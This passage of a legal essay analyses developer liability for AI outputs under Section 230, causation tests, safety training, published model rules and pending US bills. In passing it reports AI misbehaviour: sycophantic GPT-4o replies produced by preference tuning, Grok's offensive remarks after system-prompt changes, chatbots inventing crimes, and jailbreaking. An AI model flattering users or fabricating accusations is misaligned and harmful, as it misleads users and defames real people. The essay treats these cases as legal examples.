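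### Comparing texts or examining the training

An advantage of Seeborg's comparison of prompt and output in *Bouck* is that claimants can use it before discovery. For a retrieval system, the input in this comparison includes the retrieved pages as well as the prompt.

Since the comparison can mistake memorised text for invention, the developer should be free to produce the source from its training data.

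Ryan would have courts consider many more factors, including how the developer selected and prepared data, which model it chose, how it tuned and tested the model, and what it changed after release. He also lists whether an output was extracted from training data or hallucinated, and whether the user jailbroke the system. Most of the factors in the first group concern how careful the developer was. Skipping a safety test may have been negligent, but it does not help to identify who wrote an accusation, whereas extraction and prompting do.

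Comparing texts cannot resolve one kind of authorship dispute. If a hospital buys a model, tunes it further and puts it on a website, a false answer looks the same whether the developer's training or the hospital's caused it. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told GZERO Media that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. The deployer may then have a claim against the company that trained the model, he said, though much depends on what the deployer did to fine-tune it. A court dividing responsibility between the two would have to examine both stages of training. It would also have to do so if a claimant made a credible allegation, like Starbuck's, that the developer had trained its model to produce the unlawful content.

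### Would the output be unlawful without the choice?

Courts often establish causation by asking what would have happened otherwise. For a language model, the question would be whether the output would still contain the unlawful element if the developer had not made a particular choice. This test gives uneven results across the four ways of shaping a model.

**Pretraining data.** ChatGPT almost certainly would not have reproduced the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" if the lyrics had not been in its training data. That fact is useful in a copyright case, where the wrong is copying. But a model also would not repeat a blogger's libel if the developer had left out the blog, and a website would not display a libel if it had no comment section. Treating this kind of causation as contribution would make every host a contributor to whatever its users wrote, which Section 230 exists to prevent.

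**Preference tuning.** Here the answer is a matter of probability. In the earlier illustration, tuning raised the chance of a flattering reply from 10% to 45%. The share of flattering replies that would not have occurred without the tuning is about

1 − 10/45 ≈ 78%

Nobody can tell whether a particular reply belongs to that 78%, so a court that asks whether the tuning probably caused it would say yes for every flattering reply. If tuning had raised the rate only to 18%, the share would be 44%, and the court would say no every time. The answer changes at the point where tuning doubles the original rate, although the developer's conduct doesn't change there.

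The result also depends on which model GPT-4o is compared with. OpenAI might choose a version trained on slightly different signals, while a claimant might choose one that had no preference tuning. An untuned model does not reliably follow requests, so under the claimant's comparison nearly every GPT-4o reply depends on the tuning, including those that urged people to get help.

**System prompts.** Asking whether an output would have occurred without a given instruction works best for Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025. Without the unauthorised instruction, Grok would have had little reason to raise the subject in a reply about baseball, and the instruction and the remarks had the same content. The question is less reliable for the three lines that xAI blamed in July. If each line alone had been enough to make Grok praise Hitler, deleting only one would have changed nothing, so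 each would have looked harmless. An engineer would have to test the lines in combination as well as separately.

**Retrieval.** Google's software gave the model the Minnesota attorney general's announcement about other solar companies. Without it, the Overview might never have mentioned a lawsuit against Wolf River. But the same reasoning makes the attorney general a cause of the false accusation, although his announcement was apparently accurate and did not name the company. It also makes Google's search settings and its decision to offer Overviews causes. If every necessary choice is a material contribution, no online service has a defence, because, as Justice Elena Kagan said in *Gonzalez*, "you can't present this content without making choices".

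The question is therefore more useful for ruling choices out than for assigning responsibility. If an output would have been just as unlawful without a line in the prompt, and no other line could have produced the same effect, the line probably did not matter. If the choice did matter, a court still has to ask whether it supplied the unlawful element or only helped to deliver it. Writing that Wolf River was "currently facing a lawsuit" supplied the accusation against the company, whereas fetching an accurate announcement only helped to deliver it.

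## Does safety training add to a developer's responsibility?

Many of the training choices that a claimant could blame for an output are attempts to make the model safer. If every such choice counted as a contribution, a developer that did little safety work could be better off in court than one that did a great deal. An American court created a similar problem in the 1990s when it held an online service responsible for its users' posts because the service had tried to moderate its message boards.

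### *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* and Section 230(c)(2)

In 1994 anonymous posts on Money Talk, a finance board run by the online service Prodigy, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the brokerage sued Prodigy for libel. In May 1995 a New York trial court held that Prodigy was a publisher of the posts, much as a newspaper is a publisher of its readers' letters. Quartz (2026) pointed out that CompuServe, a rival that did not moderate its boards as Prodigy did, had defeated an identical claim a few years earlier. The judge in that case had compared CompuServe to a bookshop, which is liable for a libel only if it knows or has reason to know about it.

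According to a summary by Samson, the controls that counted against Prodigy included content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who enforced the guidelines. An AI developer's rules for model behaviour, output filters and raters are close equivalents. The court held Prodigy liable as a publisher even though its controls did not catch everything. Prodigy later apologised and the brokerage dropped the suit, according to the Digital Media Law Project, but other services could still conclude that it was safer not to moderate at all.

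Congress wanted services to moderate content. Cox (2020) recounted how he came to write the legislation that became Section 230, beginning in 1995. Under Section 230(c)(2), a service is not liable for voluntary, good-faith efforts to restrict access to material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the material is lawful.

That wording deals most directly with a user who sues because a service deleted his post. Stratton Oakmont complained instead that Prodigy had left posts up. According to *Zeran v. AOL* (1998), an article criticising the decision on appeal, the trial judge in *Zeran v. America Online* held that Section 230(c)(1) had reversed the *Prodigy* ruling. The congressional report on the 1996 Act describes the problem as courts treating services as publishers of "content that is not their own" because they had restricted objectionable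 material. Prodigy could easily have met the condition that the content was not its own, since strangers wrote the posts, but a developer whose model writes the text may not be able to.

### The argument that the old problem has returned

Henderson and colleagues argued in 2023 that Section 230 could now discourage the kind of work it was meant to encourage, because companies that "put their head in the sand may be immune", while those that try to improve their systems may not be. Their example is a system that copies extracts from a web page encouraging suicide. The developer may be immune, because someone else wrote the page. If the developer tunes the model to write its own, less harmful answers, those answers look more like the developer's content. No tuning works every time, so the developer could lose its immunity and then face claims over the answers that are still harmful.

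Even when a developer has no immunity, correcting its model can create evidence against it. The corrections reduce harm, but they can also show that the developer knew what the model might do. Many speech claims require proof of knowledge or recklessness, so a developer might prefer not to ask what its model was producing.

Henderson and colleagues proposed reading Section 230(c)(2) broadly, so that a developer that would not otherwise be liable for its system's design does not become liable for trying in good faith to remove false speech. They noted that this provision's protection, unlike that of Section 230(c)(1), does not depend on who created the restricted material. They also argued that the phrase "otherwise objectionable" can include false and defamatory speech, though Adam Candeub and Eugene Volokh have argued for a narrower meaning.

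They were unsure how far this could go. There is a reasonable argument for protecting a system that mostly quotes other people's pages and leaves out objectionable parts. They thought the subsection much less clearly covered a model whose messages the company had crafted itself, and they expected courts to stop short of protecting every generative model.

The subsection's wording raises another doubt because it fits some kinds of safety work better than others. It fits pretraining data filtering well, since the developer withholds existing documents, and it also fits filters that block finished answers. It fits preference tuning badly because tuning changes the odds of answers that no one has written yet, which makes it hard to say what material the developer has restricted. Even where the wording fits, a dentist suing over a conviction the model invented is complaining about what the model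 produced, not what the developer removed. The subsection would be more useful against a user who sued because a model refused to answer.

The proposal is more convincing as a limit on what claimants can argue. A court could refuse to count a good-faith filter as a contribution to the output that got past it, but still allow other claims against the developer about that output.

### How much immunity there is to lose

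For most generated text, a developer has little immunity to lose. Henderson and colleagues themselves thought that an untuned model would be unlikely to have immunity in many cases, because it writes new text. If no one else provided the content of ChatGPT's accusation against Mark Walters, that would still have been true with less safety training.

The argument therefore applies mainly to outputs with an outside author, such as quotations, accurate paraphrases and memorised text. Even for these, a developer should not lose its protection for training a model to leave the insults out of a libellous blog post. Removing the insults, like the harmless edits in *Roommates.com*, has nothing to do with what makes the post unlawful.

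A developer can lose protection when its safety training adds something false. Suppose a developer trains its model to warn people about dishonest tradesmen, and the model attaches a fraud warning to an honest roofer. The reviews the model drew on were favourable, so the accusation didn't come from an outside author. The developer would lose the defence because the warning was false, and the developer's good motive would not change who supplied it.

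A simple calculation shows when the incentive to avoid safety work would be serious. Let s₀ be the share of claims that succeed without the training and s₁ the share that succeed with it. If the damages per successful claim stay the same, the training reduces the developer's total liability when it reduces the number of claims by more than

1 − s₀/s₁

If the share rises from 30% to 40%, the training has to prevent more than 25% of the claims. If the developer was almost immune before and the share rises from 2% to 40%, the training has to prevent more than 95%. Where immunity was never available and the training gives claimants no new evidence, any reduction in harm helps. These invented figures illustrate why the problem is worst for a product that mainly quotes other people and smallest for an ordinary chatbot.

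### Knowledge and care

A better reason for concern is that safety training could help prove what a developer knew. In *Zeran* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected America Online even after it had received complaints about a post. One of the court's reasons was that, if knowledge were enough for liability, a service that screened its users' posts would face more liability because it would learn of more potential libels. Section 230 may not protect developers for text that a model writes, so they could face the problem the court described, as Meta did in *Bouck* when its automated review counted against it.

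But corrections usually prove less than Henderson and colleagues feared. They pointed out that courts applying the actual malice standard generally require knowledge of a particular falsehood. Tuning a model to make fewer accusations shows that its developer knew the model invented crimes, not that it knew of an invented crime attributed to Walters. Finding and correcting a specific accusation is also the opposite of reckless disregard for the truth. The most damaging evidence against a developer would be a test report that identifies the accusation, followed by the release of a model that still makes it.

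A developer cannot reliably avoid knowledge of harmful outputs by refusing to test, because injured people may write to it, as Starbuck did. The law also treats wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge in some settings. Henderson and colleagues quote a definition from a patent case, under which a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. It is unsettled how widely courts would apply wilful blindness to AI developers.

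Safety training can also help disprove intent. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to assist criminals. A developer that has trained its model to refuse requests for such a manual has good evidence that it did not mean to assist them, even if a user eventually gets one from the model.

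In negligence, a claimant need only show that the developer should have known of the danger, so a developer is better defended by careful testing than by ignorance. For this reason, OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped its defence against Walters. The table shows these effects separately for five decisions. All its entries are legal argument, because no court has ruled on these decisions in a chatbot case.

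| Decision | Effect on Section 230 | As evidence of knowledge or intent | As evidence of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering self-harm instructions out of training data | None: removing text supplies nothing unlawful | Shows awareness of the danger and an intention to avoid it | Helps the developer |
| Tuning a model not to accuse private people of crimes | Little or none | Shows general awareness of invented accusations | Helps, especially if tests show that it works |
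| Writing a fixed reply for users in a crisis | No defence for errors in the reply, which is the developer's own text | Shows that the developer expected such conversations | Helps if the advice is sound |
| Finding a specific false accusation and releasing the model anyway | None | Strong evidence against the developer | Hurts the developer |
| Deciding not to test | None | Makes actual knowledge harder to prove, unless the developer was wilfully blind | Hurts the developer |

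Some work that reduces legal risk does not make a model more accurate. Henderson and colleagues warned that a developer worried about libel might tune its model to say only positive things about people, because software can detect a positive tone much more easily than it can check a fact. Such a model could omit that someone is a sexual predator, and the tuning might not protect the developer from liability either. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against school districts that had recommended a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct, after he allegedly molested a student at his next school. Henderson and colleagues also cited OpenAI's finding that preference tuning made GPT-4's confidence a less accurate guide to whether it was right. A claimant would therefore do better to ask what a particular piece of training was for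 and whether the developer measured its effects than to ask how much safety training the developer did.

### Corrections made after an injury

The law of evidence already partly protects a defendant that fixes a problem. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a later improvement that would have made the injury less likely as proof of negligence or a defective design. The claimant can use it for other purposes, such as showing that an improvement was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

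This protection covers only injuries that happened before the correction. If a developer corrects its model in June, a person injured in May cannot use the correction to prove negligence, but a person injured in July can, because by then it is part of what the developer knew. The rule also protects the correction better than the investigation behind it. Many courts admit a company's analysis of what went wrong, which could make a developer reluctant to publish an account as frank as OpenAI's on GPT-4o.

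California's version is weaker. It bars such evidence as proof of negligence, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict product liability. Adam Raine's parents are making both kinds of claim in a California court, so they could try to use the sycophancy test that OpenAI added after his death to show that the earlier design was defective, but not that OpenAI was negligent.

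### Published rules for model behaviour

Developers increasingly publish descriptions of the behaviour they want from their models. OpenAI's Model Spec has been public since May 2024. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The constitution relies mainly on judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, reported that the company had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

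These differences affect what each document can prove. OpenAI's reward signals partly measure agreement with the Model Spec, so a change in the Spec's wording may help explain a change in ChatGPT's replies. Microsoft's draft cannot explain anything its models did in 2026, but it could show which dangers the company had recognised. A breach of Anthropic's constitution will often be harder to establish than a breach of a fixed rule, because people can disagree about what good judgement required.

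The simplest case for a claimant is a reply that follows the developer's rules and causes harm. The developer cannot call the reply a malfunction, so the dispute is over whether the rule was reasonable. The Raines use this argument when they criticise the alleged instruction to the model not to leave a conversation about suicide.

When a model's reply breaks its developer's rules, the legal effect of those rules depends on whether the claim is about intent or care. A rule against false accusations is evidence that the developer did not want one, which helps it against a claim of actual malice. The rule would not restore a Section 230 defence. In negligence cases, courts often admit a company's own rules as evidence of what it thought safe and practical, but breaking them is not usually negligence by itself. If it were, a cautious company would face a higher legal standard than a careless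 competitor, and companies would have a reason to write less demanding rules.

It also matters whether the model or the developer's employees broke the rules. A model can break a rule even though its developer trained and tested it carefully. It is much more damaging to the developer if employees skipped a test that the company's procedures required, or released a model after it failed one. OpenAI cautioned in the February 2025 Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. That warning makes a single departure from the Spec less surprising, but it also shows that OpenAI knew departures would happen, so a claimant can ask what the company did to measure them.

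Published rules can also work as promises. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the company behind an anonymous messaging app had told users that it would unmask and ban people who sent harassing messages. A family alleged that the company did not do so and that their son died by suicide after being harassed. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the product liability claims but let the misrepresentation claims proceed. A developer that tells parents its chatbot will never discuss methods of suicide would be taking a similar risk. A developer that describes what it is trying to achieve is making less of a promise, particularly if it admits that the model will sometimes fall short.

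### What new laws would change

Congress has not decided whether Section 230 covers generative AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of AI bills last updated on 3 August, includes only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act. Bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who won control of both chambers in November, are preparing new bills on testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The table's last column is a prediction.

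| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Introduced in 2023; lapsed | Encourages it: developers would have no immunity to protect by avoiding it |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025; not enacted | Encourages safer design but discourages precise promises |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft from March 2026 | Encourages it for AI; repealing Section 230 could discourage moderation of users' posts |
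| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Mildly encourages it |
| RISE Act | Introduced in 2025; not enacted | Encourages disclosure of faults, though not necessarily their repair |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Requires safety plans and audits for large developers |
| Senate bill on catastrophic risks | No text published when the talks were reported in September 2026 | Encourages work on extreme dangers, with little effect on libel |

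In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 immunity for claims based on generative AI (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, 2023). The Deepfake Liability Act, introduced in the House in December 2025, uses the same idea. It would also require platforms to meet a duty of care and run a reasonable process for dealing with cyberstalking and intimate privacy violations to keep their immunity for other content (Free Speech Coalition, *Deepfake Liability Act*).

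If all AI output were excluded from immunity, developers would not have to worry about losing immunity by tuning their models. But they could also be held liable when a model accurately quoted a newspaper. Henderson and colleagues feared that broad liability might make some models impossible to offer, since no safeguard is perfect.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would go much further, repealing Section 230 entirely two years after enactment. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft's new negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. A claimant would not have to show that a reasonable alternative existed if a design were "manifestly unreasonable". Those rules would give developers a strong incentive to prevent harm. But repeal would remove the provisions that reversed *Stratton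 Oakmont*, so a service that moderated its users' posts could again face the argument that moderation made it a publisher.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. A summary by PolicyRisk lists four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. A breach of a safety law would count as a defect. Evidence of careful testing would help a developer accused of careless design. If the claim is that the product was dangerous when sold, care might not be enough, so safety training would help the developer only if it prevented the injury. Liability for broken promises could lead companies to make their published rules vaguer.

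Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* concluded that classifying AI systems as products would rule out arguments for Section 230 immunity. That may be too confident, because the claimant in *M.P. v. Meta* called Facebook's algorithm a defective product and still lost under Section 230. Congress would do better to state the exclusion explicitly. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, the Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. This might compensate more people, but it cannot change how a developer trained an old model.

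Tsalidis (2026) drafted *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, for the Future of Life Institute. The bill would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and would list factors for deciding whether a model is defective. If those factors included the quality of a developer's testing, the bill would reward safety work more directly than a rule based only on the injury.

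California's AB 316 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else, and can therefore rely on its safety work. AB 316 does not affect Section 230, which a state cannot override.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). If a company then ignored its own plan, that would be a breach of law, with possible penalties, as well as evidence of carelessness. The Senate negotiators'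 bill would also override state AI laws, and would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told senators that broad preemption would recreate the effects of Section 230 by leaving injured people with little recourse. The effect would depend on which claims the law preserves. Blackburn's draft, for example, preserves generally applicable state law, including common law, so ordinary negligence claims could continue. A law that also preempted those claims would remove one of the main financial reasons to test a model.

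The RISE Act would protect AI developers from some claims over errors that arise when professionals, such as doctors, use their products. In return, developers would have to disclose information including base prompts and known failure modes, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The bill's text, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, would still allow state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work. The bill addresses the fear that knowledge will be used against a developer, because recording a fault would help earn protection. However, a patient injured by a disclosed fault might be able to sue only the doctor.

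Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes such immunity as a "carrot" that encourages companies to be open, and liability as a "stick" that deters harm and compensates victims. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which leaves open who should pay. Two bills from the same month concern harm done by AI agents. One, from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The other, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

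Henderson and colleagues suggested a compromise between immunity and strict liability for defamation by AI. Liability would depend on whether a company had used standard practices to reduce false speech, instead of on its state of mind. A company that followed those practices would have a safe harbour, and could also have to correct a persistent error after receiving notice of it. A record of corrections would then help the developer instead of proving that it knew about the falsehoods. It is hard to decide which practices should qualify, because a list written in 2023 would already be out of date, and a developer could follow every item on it while its model kept producing false accusations against the same person.
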